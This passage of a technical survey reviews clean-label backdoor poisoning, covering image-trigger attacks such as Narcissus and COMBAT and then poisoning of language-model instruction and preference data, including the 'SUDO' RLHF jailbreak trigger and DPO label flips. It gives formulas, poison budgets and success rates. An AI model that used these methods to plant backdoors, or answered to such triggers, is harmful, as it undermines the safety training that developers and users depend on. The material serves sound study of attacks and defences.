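Blending codes worked less well than adversarial perturbation. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended images are merely blurry, so the network can fit their labels with only a weak response to the patch. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network can fit the label only if the patch outweighs those features, as it must at test time. Consistent with this idea, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, while heavy noise, which wipes out the image's own features, ruined it.

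Both methods need example images from every class to train either the surrogate or the generator, but these don't have to be the victim's own images. Turner and colleagues also built perturbations on a surrogate of a different design, trained on a similar public dataset. The attack became weaker but still worked clearly better than the plain patch.

### Patterns that stand out from photographs

Instead of weakening the picture's own features, an attacker can choose a trigger that the network detects very easily. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, spread a faint signal over the whole image. On MNIST they used a ramp, which brightens the image gradually from left to right:

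$$v(i,j) = \frac{\Delta\, j}{m}$$

where $j$ is the column, $m$ the number of columns and $\Delta$ the strength. Handwritten digits have a plain dark background, so a network can detect the ramp although a person hardly sees it. For the more varied images of traffic signs, they used a wave, $v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi f j/m)$, with $f$ cycles across the image.

The attacker needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the victim model, but has to alter many images. Each MNIST class has about 6,000 training images, so the smallest share in the table is about 1,200 images. The two figures in each cell are the success rates with the ramp at its training strength and at double that strength.

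| Share of target class altered | Target "2" | Target "4" | Target "7" | Target "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% → 91% | 23% → 34% | 28% → 45% | 67% → 86% |
| 30% | 71% → 88% | 67% → 86% | 49% → 77% | 73% → 88% |
| 40% | 85% → 96% | 69% → 88% | 70% → 86% | 91% → 99% |

The success rate dropped quickly when less than 20% of the target class's images were altered. Altering too many is also a problem, because Barni and colleagues want the network to treat the signal as sufficient but not necessary for the target class, and a network trained with the signal on nearly every target image may come to require it. On traffic signs, the attack often needed a much stronger wave at test time. The success rates for traffic signs also overstate how well the attack worked, because they average over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

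*Checkerboard*, from May 2026, asks which faint pattern would stand out most from ordinary photographs, and answers with a formula. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each pixel by a weight, with $w$ the list of weights, and adds up the results. Adding a pattern $\delta$ with strength $\alpha$ shifts the total by $\alpha\, w^\top \delta$. The total also varies from photograph to photograph, with variance $w^\top \Sigma\, w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images. Dividing the squared shift by the summed variance of clean and triggered images, and choosing the best possible detector, gives

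$$\max_w \frac{\alpha^2 (w^\top \delta)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w} = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

The attacker should therefore pick a pattern along which photographs vary very little. Estimating $\Sigma$ would require images, so the method replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. The attacker then chooses a brightness change $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for every pixel so as to maximise

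$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and it reaches 4 only when one neighbour is 1 and the other −1. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair of neighbours at once and also makes every $g_i^2$ equal to 1, so nothing can beat it. The corner-pixel attack of Rong and colleagues relied on the same property of photographs when its learned grids took differences between neighbouring pixels.

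The attacker adds this pattern to randomly chosen images of the target class. This takes less than a tenth of a second, while attacks that optimise their poison take roughly 1,000 to 100,000 seconds. The attacker needs to know only that the task involves natural images. The table gives success rates with the trigger at its training strength and at 1.5 times that strength. CelebA-8 is a set of face photographs in eight classes, and IN-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

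| Dataset | Images altered | Share of target class | Success, same strength | Success, 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.4% | 99.5% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.8% | 98.1% |

Models trained on clean data assigned at most 5.2% of checkerboard images to the target class, so the poisoning causes the effect. On CIFAR-10, altering a single image gave a success rate of 74.4%. On IN-100, 0.4% of the training set is two fifths of the target class, which makes that result less striking.

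On CIFAR-10, the attack's success depended heavily on the exact pattern, with 20 images and the same strength used in every test. Random noise succeeded 0.6% of the time, a checkerboard of 2-by-2-pixel blocks 33.9%, and vertical stripes 84.0%. Maximising the original formula, with $\Sigma$ estimated from the real images, produced a coloured pattern that succeeded only 10.2% of the time. Restricting the pattern to changes in brightness alone raised this to 93.5%, but that restriction does not follow from the formula, which leaves a gap in the theory.

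This result seems to conflict with the idea that the attacker has to make images harder to recognise, since the method has no step for doing so. The checkerboard itself may make them somewhat harder to recognise. During training, the altered images had losses similar to or higher than those of clean images, whereas a trigger that the network learned as an easy shortcut should have lowered them.

Other network designs learn the pattern less readily. With 20 altered CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 50.2% on a compact transformer and 35.8% on a small vision transformer. Because the pattern is fine-grained, heavy blurring reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, though an attacker who switched to 2-by-2 blocks and altered 100 images could raise it again to between 51% and 71%.

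### Hiding the trigger until test time

In all these attacks, a careful inspector could in principle find the trigger in the training images. Two older methods, Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, leave the trigger out of the training data. The attacker perturbs target-class images so that they affect training the way mislabeled source-class images with the trigger would.

Hidden Trigger does this by matching the network's internal representation $\phi$. For a target-class image $x_t$ and a source-class image $x_s$, the attacker looks for a small perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

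$$\big\lVert \phi(x_t + \delta) - \phi(T(x_s)) \big\rVert^2$$

The altered image still looks like a deer to a person, but the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a truck with the trigger. Training then teaches the network to associate that region of its representation with the label "deer", and real trucks with the trigger fall in the same region. Sleeper Agent instead perturbs the images until the gradient they produce points in the same direction as the gradient from triggered source images labelled as the target. FLIP uses a similar idea but keeps the pixels fixed and searches for labels.

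According to *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), Hidden Trigger requires a trained feature extractor, and its original experiments assumed that the victim would fine-tune the same extractor. Sleeper Agent requires the victim model or a group of surrogates trained on data from all classes. Both attacks work for one source class at a time. When Zeng and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with 25 altered images, Hidden Trigger succeeded 4.9% of the time and Sleeper Agent 6.0%.

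Matching is more useful when the trigger is a physical object, because the attacker then doesn't have to edit the image at test time. Dao, Doan and Wong photographed volunteers wearing accessories such as sunglasses, and cats next to objects such as a tennis ball, for their 2026 conference paper *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. Their attacker wants the network to classify any such photograph from one source class as the target class. The victim fine-tunes a network pretrained on a large collection, using the poisoned data. In the table, the attacker altered 10% of the target class, and the victim retrained all of the network's parameters. The last column gives the result of inserting source-class photographs containing the object with false labels.

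| Trigger | Images altered | Gradient matching | Feature matching | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 30 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard | 26 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 27 | 75.3% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
| Phone | 30 | 61.5% | 32.2% | 56.4% |

Sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face, but a tennis ball is harder to use because it can appear anywhere and at any size. For the harder objects, gradient matching with correct labels did slightly better than the dirty-label attack, which uses false labels. Dao and colleagues explain that a few dozen mislabelled photographs show only a few of the ways a ball can appear, whereas the optimised perturbations condense information from many photographs.

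But the test favours the attacker. The researchers used half of the trigger photographs to design the perturbations, then measured success on all of them, so half of the test images were not new. The attacker also needs the training data and the victim's network design. Perturbations designed with a ResNet-18 succeeded 0.4% of the time against a MobileNet. Using four surrogate designs together raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of the four victim networks, but the four included each victim's own design, so this doesn't show that the attack would work on an unfamiliar network.

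With the same triggers, Sleeper Agent reached 62.9% for the tennis ball and 51.1% for the phone, while Hidden Trigger stayed near zero. Hidden Trigger pairs individual images, whereas the newer feature-matching attack aligns the average representation of all the altered images with that of all the trigger photographs.

### Designing a trigger around the target class

A patch or a tennis ball has nothing to do with the target class, so the network must learn the connection from scratch. Narcissus, the attack that Zeng and colleagues propose, uses a trigger that already resembles the target class from the network's point of view. With $D_t$ for the available target-class images and $t$ for the target label, the attacker solves

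$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, t\big)$$

The solution is a single faint pattern that makes a surrogate model more confident in classifying every bird image as a bird. This is almost the reverse of the adversarial perturbation, which makes each bird harder to recognise.

The attacker needs images of the target class and some public images on the same general subject. To attack CIFAR-10, the researchers trained the surrogate model on Tiny-ImageNet, making sure that no classes overlapped, and then briefly on CIFAR-10's bird images. With 25 altered images, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. The success rate was 99.9% with three altered photographs of one person in a face-recognition dataset of 83 people, and 85.8% with 50 altered images on Tiny-ImageNet. All three results depend on tripling the strength of the trigger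 at test time.

Unlike a fixed patch, a trigger optimised to look like the target class might fool a model that nobody has poisoned. The supposed backdoor is then just an adversarial perturbation. In the 2024 paper *COMBAT*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues tested for this after training a generator network to produce a faint trigger for each image. Without a safeguard, the triggers succeeded 94.7% of the time on a poisoned model and 91.3% of the time on an unpoisoned one, so the poisoning contributed only about three percentage points.

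Their full method, COMBAT, adds a clean classifier $h$ that must still recognise the triggered image. With $G$ for the generator, $f$ for a surrogate, $c$ for the target class and $y$ for the true label, it minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(f(G(x)),\, c\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert \text{noise} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2\, L\big(h(G(x)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The surrogate and the generator take turns training. The surrogate takes a training step on data poisoned by the current generator, just as the victim will later train on poisoned data, and the generator then adapts to the changed surrogate. With the safeguard in place, the success rate was 97.7% on a poisoned model and 6.6% on an unpoisoned one. Zeng and colleagues list a rate of 0.4% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on clean data, but they don't specify in their table which attack's trigger they used.

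Reaching 97.7% required altering 2,500 images, half of the target class. Huynh and colleagues ran several earlier attacks with 2,500 altered images and again with only 25. They measured success over images of all classes and did not magnify the Narcissus trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | 2,500 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch with correct labels | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial perturbation and patch | 65.7% | 0.8% |
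| Wave | 69.4% | 0.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.9% | 9.1% |
| Narcissus | 89.1% | 47.9% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 72.3% |

In the 25-image test, Sleeper Agent, Narcissus and COMBAT were also allowed to change each pixel somewhat more, so the drop between columns slightly understates the effect of using fewer images. The Narcissus figure halves when the trigger is left at its training strength, so half of the headline result depends on magnifying the trigger.

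COMBAT requires the whole training set to train its surrogate model, but the surrogate doesn't need to have the victim's exact architecture. On CIFAR-10, triggers made with one network succeeded between 87% and 99% of the time on three others. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 83.8% when the architectures matched to 23.1% when the victim was a vision transformer, possibly because 13,000 images are too few to train a transformer well.

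### Choosing which images to alter

All of these methods can pick target-class images at random. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead selects images that are already hard to recognise, so that the model learns to rely strongly on the trigger without any perturbation. The attacker supplies the data for one class and sees nothing else, like a user who sends photographs of their own face to a recognition system.

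Without the other classes, the attacker can't train a surrogate to find out which images are difficult. A network that somebody else has trained on a large public collection serves as a substitute. It turns each image into a list of numbers $z$, and the attacker scores the image by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the class:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( 1 - \frac{z^\top z_i}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert z_i \rVert} \right)$$

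The researchers used 50 neighbours. A deer photographed from an odd angle gets a high score because few other deer look like it. The scores correlated moderately (0.50) with a measure of difficulty that this attacker couldn't have computed, because it required a model trained on all the classes. The attacker doesn't need to train anything and can use any kind of trigger.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10, 500 images altered | Random images | Unusual images |
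|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Blended picture | 37.6% | 52.9% |
| Wave | 60.5% | 80.6% |

The same selection also raised the success rate of Narcissus, which uses an optimised trigger. With 25 images, the rate was 56.2% for random images, 89.7% for the most unusual ones and 13.1% for the most typical ones. An attack's reported success can therefore depend greatly on which images the researchers happen to draw.

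The plain patch is an unreliable attack, but it sometimes works. With 500 randomly chosen images, Nguyen and colleagues reached a surprisingly high 45.0%, and 78.4% on a VGG-19 network, whereas Huynh and colleagues got 5.5% with five times as many images. Much of the difference may come from the patch's position and design, and from how the owner crops and mirrors images.

On German traffic signs, selection brought much smaller gains. With 10% of the target class altered, the patch's success rate rose from 5.8% to 10.9% and the wave's from 48.1% to 57.1%. The network that scored the images was trained on everyday photographs, so its scores may be a poor measure of how unusual a traffic sign image is.

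### What the theory guarantees

Suppose a clean-label attacker wants a model to classify trucks carrying a trigger as deer. The model trains on triggered images of deer, not on triggered trucks labelled "deer", so its behaviour on triggered trucks is an extrapolation. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove conditions under which this extrapolation must work.

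Their bound on ordinary errors is simple. If the attacker alters a share $\alpha$ of the target class and there are $N$ training examples, then with high probability

$$\text{clean error} \le \frac{4 - 2\alpha}{1 - \alpha} \times \text{training error} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 4.2, and for $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 6. A network that fits the poisoned data almost perfectly will therefore also do well on clean images, if there is enough data. The bound holds for any trigger.

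For triggered images, the proof compares the victim with a model trained on clean data and needs three conditions.

- The trigger acts as an adversarial perturbation on target-class images, so the clean model no longer recognises a triggered deer.
- The trigger looks much the same on images of every class.
- The trigger is a shortcut. The extra confidence in "deer" that the victim has and the clean model lacks is about the same whether the network sees the trigger alone or on top of an image.

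The victim has learned to label triggered deer correctly, and the clean model can't. The argument is that the victim's extra confidence must come from the trigger, because the clean model can use everything else in the picture. The trigger is the same on a truck and adds the same confidence there, so the victim labels the truck "deer" as well. The first condition is a formal version of the advice to make the image harder to recognise.

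The resulting bound on the attacker's failure rate contains the training loss divided by $\alpha$, so it is uninformative for the attacks that poison the fewest images. With 20 of 5,000 images poisoned, $\alpha$ is 0.004, and a training loss of 0.01 adds 2.5 to the bound, although a failure rate can't exceed 1. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, because the Narcissus attack works even though its trigger makes target-class images easier for the surrogate to recognise, contrary to the first condition.

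### Generated training images

Dataset owners with few photographs increasingly add synthetic ones, and whoever supplies the synthetic images can poison them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from six small datasets and used an image generator to make four new pictures from each original. Existing attacks did poorly on the generated pictures. COMBAT's average success rate was 22.7% when the researchers poisoned only original photographs and 7.9% when they poisoned generated ones. Narcissus's rate fell from 25.3% to 18.4%.

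Their own attack places the trigger inside the generator. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, converts an image into a compact internal representation, adds noise, and then removes the noise step by step. At an intermediate step the attacker changes the representation $\mathbf{z}$ to

$$\mathbf{z}' = (1 + w)\,\mathbf{z} + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the same for all poisoned images. The attacker tunes both so that a surrogate classifier assigns the finished images to the target class. The remaining steps smooth away visible traces. Twenty people who knew what to look for tried to pick one poisoned image out of five and were wrong 80.2% of the time, which is what guessing would produce.

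The attacker needs the original photographs, control of the generator and, for the main results, a surrogate model with the same design as the victim's. With 20% of the target class poisoned (about 100 images if the class has 100 originals and 400 generated pictures), the attack's success rate averaged 71.7%. It ranged from 39.9% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.3% on a reduced CIFAR-10. When the victim's design differed from the surrogate's, the success rate was between 50% and 98% on the three datasets tested.

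Xiang and colleagues attribute the weakness of older attacks to the first condition from Yu and colleagues. They measured how confidently a clean model still recognises target-class images after the trigger is added. On a reduced ten-class ImageNet, that confidence was 0.33 for original photographs and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits their explanation. On a dataset of pets, it was almost the same for both (0.29 and 0.30), yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% with original photographs to 4.4% with generated ones, so something else must also contribute.

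The attacker also tunes the new trigger until an unpoisoned surrogate outputs the target class, which is the kind of optimisation that produced adversarial perturbations in the *COMBAT* experiments. The main comparison doesn't include the same trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned victim, so it is unclear how much of the 71.7% comes from the poisoned training images rather than the trigger alone.

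## Labels as written responses and preferences in language models

In image classification, a label is one class from a fixed list. Most chatbot training examples have no class, and what serves as the label depends on the stage of training.

| Stage | The model is given | What plays the part of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | A text, such as a film review | A class, such as "positive" |
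| Pretraining | A document up to some point | The next token (a word or piece of a word) |
| Instruction tuning | A prompt | A written response |
| Preference training | A prompt and two responses | An annotator's choice between the responses |

In pretraining, the text supplies its own labels, so whoever writes a web page controls both input and label. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired with responses that people or other models have written. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, the loss is

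$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. This is the same loss as for an image classifier, added up over the tokens. A response of 200 tokens therefore acts as 200 labels in a row, which gives an attacker far more room than a choice among ten classes.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a dirty-label attack in which the wrong label is a false response. The user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito. The response corrects the user in ordinary training examples but agrees that it is Quito in poisoned ones, where the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:".

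The label in preference training is much smaller, a single choice between two responses. One common method uses these choices to train a reward model $r$, which scores responses, by minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes its own responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusts it towards responses with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In both cases, a dishonest annotator can swap $y^+$ and $y^-$. Some newer methods score responses with automatic checks instead, and Sanderson, Wang and colleagues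 (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, point out that these methods have no preference label to falsify.

### What a correct label means for text

In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) apply the usual definition of a clean-label attack to language models, but warn that the field's terms come from classification and don't fully fit models that generate text. For a written response, the closest equivalent of a correct label is a reasonable reply to the prompt. But most prompts have many reasonable replies, so an attacker can choose among them without writing anything false. For example, the backdoor in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) targets the length of the model's answers, and a long answer can still be correct.

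Preference labels are even harder to judge as right or wrong. Sanderson and colleagues show two replies to a question about why some people refuse the COVID-19 vaccine. The original annotator preferred the reply that mentions fears of side effects to the one that declines to speculate because the vaccines are tested and safe. The poisoned version reverses this choice, and many readers would find the reversed label at least as sensible as the original.

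In text classification, "clean-label" keeps its usual meaning. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses writing style as the trigger. The attacker instructs GPT-3.5 to rewrite film reviews in the style of the Bible with mildly positive sentiment, then adds the rewritten reviews to the training data with the label "positive". At test time, the attacker rewrites a negative review in the same style.

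Wencong You and colleagues tested this on SST-2, which has 6,920 training reviews, with the language model RoBERTa as the classifier. With poisoned reviews equal to 1% of the training data, or about 69 reviews, the attack success rate was 92.0%. It was only 26.1% when the reviews imitated tweets. An older method of imitating the Bible reached 19.1%, and inserting the nonsense word "cf" into correctly labelled reviews reached 6.9%. The nonsense word probably fails because the network can fit the label without it, as with a plain patch on correctly labelled images. The researchers argue that a model learns a style as a shortcut when it differs enough from the style of the ordinary training texts.

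Attackers could also strengthen the attacks by choosing the rewritten reviews that a clean classifier was least likely to label positive. Some clean-label image attacks similarly choose target-class images that are hard to recognise.

To check that the labels were correct, You and colleagues first asked workers on Mechanical Turk to judge the sentiment of the reviews. The workers did barely better than chance, even on the original reviews, so the researchers hired five computer science graduate students instead. Whether a label looks correct depends a good deal on who judges it, even when there are only two classes.

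In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) poisoned instruction-tuning data with responses that contain nothing harmful. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and paired each with the single-word response "Sure". They added an equal number of other harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, and mixed both sets into ordinary instructions to make datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

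With about 50 poisoned examples, Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters answered "Sure" to nearly all triggered requests, and often then complied. With the trigger, the share of harmful responses was as high as 80%, and on average about five times the share without it. GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop.

Tan and colleagues call this a "benign-label" attack rather than a clean-label one, because "Sure" replaces the refusal that the model would have given. A filter that scans only the responses would find nothing wrong, but a reviewer who reads the prompt and response together could notice that the model is agreeing to a harmful request it should refuse. Tan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which "Sure" followed harmless questions, where it is an appropriate answer, and the success rate was only about 10%.

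### How much preference data an attacker has to alter

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attacker who works as an annotator. The annotator writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger "SUDO" to the end of each, and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The researchers simulated this by altering a random share of a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and measured how often each scored the safer response higher.

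| Comparisons altered | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

A model that ranks 73.3% of pairs correctly would rank 26.7% correctly if the trigger reversed every ranking. With 10% of the comparisons altered, the trigger lowers the smaller reward model's accuracy almost to that level. The 42.5% in the second row corresponds to reversing about two thirds of the rankings, if correct and incorrect rankings are equally likely to be reversed. That took only 212 altered comparisons, and accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

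The language model that learns from these scores was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr altered 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. Altering 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes instead of one, but the backdoor was weaker. Altering 3% was also enough if all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other harmful topics.

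Part of the reason is that the attacker loses control after the reward model is trained. During PPO, the language model writes the responses and the reward model scores them, so the language model has to produce a harmful response on its own before the algorithm can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates wrong labels well because honest annotators often disagree. Their attacker still had an important advantage, because they assumed that the developer reuses the poisoned prompts during PPO.

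The 5% figure may be too low for an attacker who controls only preferences. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in the earlier supervised fine-tuning. They state that the attack works without this, but Sanderson and colleagues found that with the newer Llama 3 8B, poisoned preferences made the model's responses to the trigger more harmful only if the attacker had also poisoned the instruction data. The experiments used different models and training settings, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

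DPO seems easier to attack. It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant. The attacker's preferred response appears in the loss itself, so the model doesn't have to come up with it. When Sanderson and colleagues added a trigger phrase to 1.5% of the prompts and swapped the preferences, Qwen3 1.7B complied with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests. With 2% it complied with all of them.

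Poisoning 0.5% of the instruction data and 1% of the preference data also gave a success rate of 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a budget of 1.5% between two stages, but the percentages refer to different totals. The 0.5% is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 22, and the 1% is a share of Anthropic's comparisons, or about 425 if Sanderson and colleagues used the same number as Rando and Tramèr. The combined attack therefore altered roughly 450 examples, compared with about 640 for altering 1.5% of the preferences alone.

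A different target behaviour gave much weaker results. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger is any prompt about AI, and the attacker wants the model to express a negative opinion of AI. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, DPO produced success rates of 30% on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. Both models still learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs. This may be because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses. If the probability of the rejected response falls from one in a thousand to one in ten million, the loss goes down, even if the probability of the attacker's response stays at one in a million. The model then prefers the attacker's response but almost never writes it.

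### Swapping preferences without a trigger

An attacker can also swap preferences and leave the prompts and responses untouched, which is the counterpart of the label flips on images. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that these flips have a convenient property under DPO. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in square brackets in the DPO loss, now taken between the first response and the second, and let $o$ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(o\beta\Delta)$, and its gradient is

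$$g = -o\beta\,\sigma(-o\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta$$

Reversing the sign of $o$ and subtracting the original gradient gives

$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g = o\beta\,\big[\sigma(o\beta\Delta) + \sigma(-o\beta\Delta)\big]\,\nabla\Delta = o\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

because the two terms in the bracket always add up to 1. In a log-linear model, where the logarithm of each response's probability is linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, $\nabla\Delta$ never changes. Each flip then adds the same vector to the gradient throughout training, and the attacker can look for a set of flips whose vectors add up to the desired push. A FLIP attacker has no such luxury and has to sample many checkpoints from surrogate training runs. But large language models are not log-linear, so for them the vector drifts as training proceeds.

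Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how few flips can steer a model towards behaviour the attacker has chosen. They write this as a convex optimisation problem, with upper and lower bounds on the minimum number, and use it to remove unnecessary flips from existing attacks. The reduction is greatest when the reward model uses few features compared with the number of comparisons. The target behaviour need not depend on a trigger, so these results don't by themselves show that swapped preferences can implant a backdoor.

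### Whether larger models need more poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their percentage of the training data. Attackers therefore may not need proportionally more poisoned examples as training sets grow. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

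Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken text.

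They found much the same in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$, the results fit the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

For a fixed success rate, $0.86^{k} \ln n$ has to stay constant. Going from $n = 1{,}000$ to $n = 100{,}000$ therefore requires only

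$$\frac{\ln(\ln 100{,}000 / \ln 1{,}000)}{-\ln 0.86} \approx 3.4$$

additional poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same range of data.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when a trigger appears. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

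The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of data but did not compare a range of model sizes. The main evidence on model size comes from the pretraining experiments, which used a simple backdoor and models of at most 13 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues found a similar threshold of about 50 examples on their two Llama models, but 8 billion parameters is also small for a modern language model.

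In their fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues always included as many untriggered harmful requests with refusals as triggered ones with harmful answers. The clean data they added contained only harmless instructions. Their result shows that a large amount of unrelated data barely weakens the attack, but it does not show what happens when a developer adds many more refusals.

Attack success can also vary widely with the choice of poisoned examples, even when their number is fixed. In each of three backdoor settings on LLaMA-3-8B, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) drew different sets of the same size from the same pool. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

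More complicated behaviour may also need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the model's later training stages. Even the lower rate is about three times the share that was enough for gibberish in the 13-billion-parameter model. The experiment used one training run per setting and measured the backdoor after later training, so it doesn't directly contradict Souly and colleagues.

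### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with almost no effect by themselves can create a backdoor once the developer adds clean examples of the same kind. Most of their experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b.

In one experiment, 600 poisoned prompts begin with the name Michael and ask for a kind of bird. The responses are obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The clean examples are the same requests from Alice or James, answered with names from the book that are still in use. Clarke and colleagues then asked the models general questions and had another language model judge whether the answers sounded like a 19th-century person's.

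After training on the poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave old-fashioned answers to 8.1% of questions that mentioned Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9%, and it reached 77.3% on Gemma-3-4b. The rate stayed low for other names. Clarke and colleagues found the judge lenient, so the exact rates may be too high, but leniency would not explain why the rate was high only for Michael. The poisoned responses are outdated but not unreasonable answers to the request, so this is close to a clean-label attack.

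The effect was also strong for a trait passed through a teacher model's text. Adding 100,000 clean examples to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the success rate from 0% to 72.0%. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so the longer training did not cause the increase.

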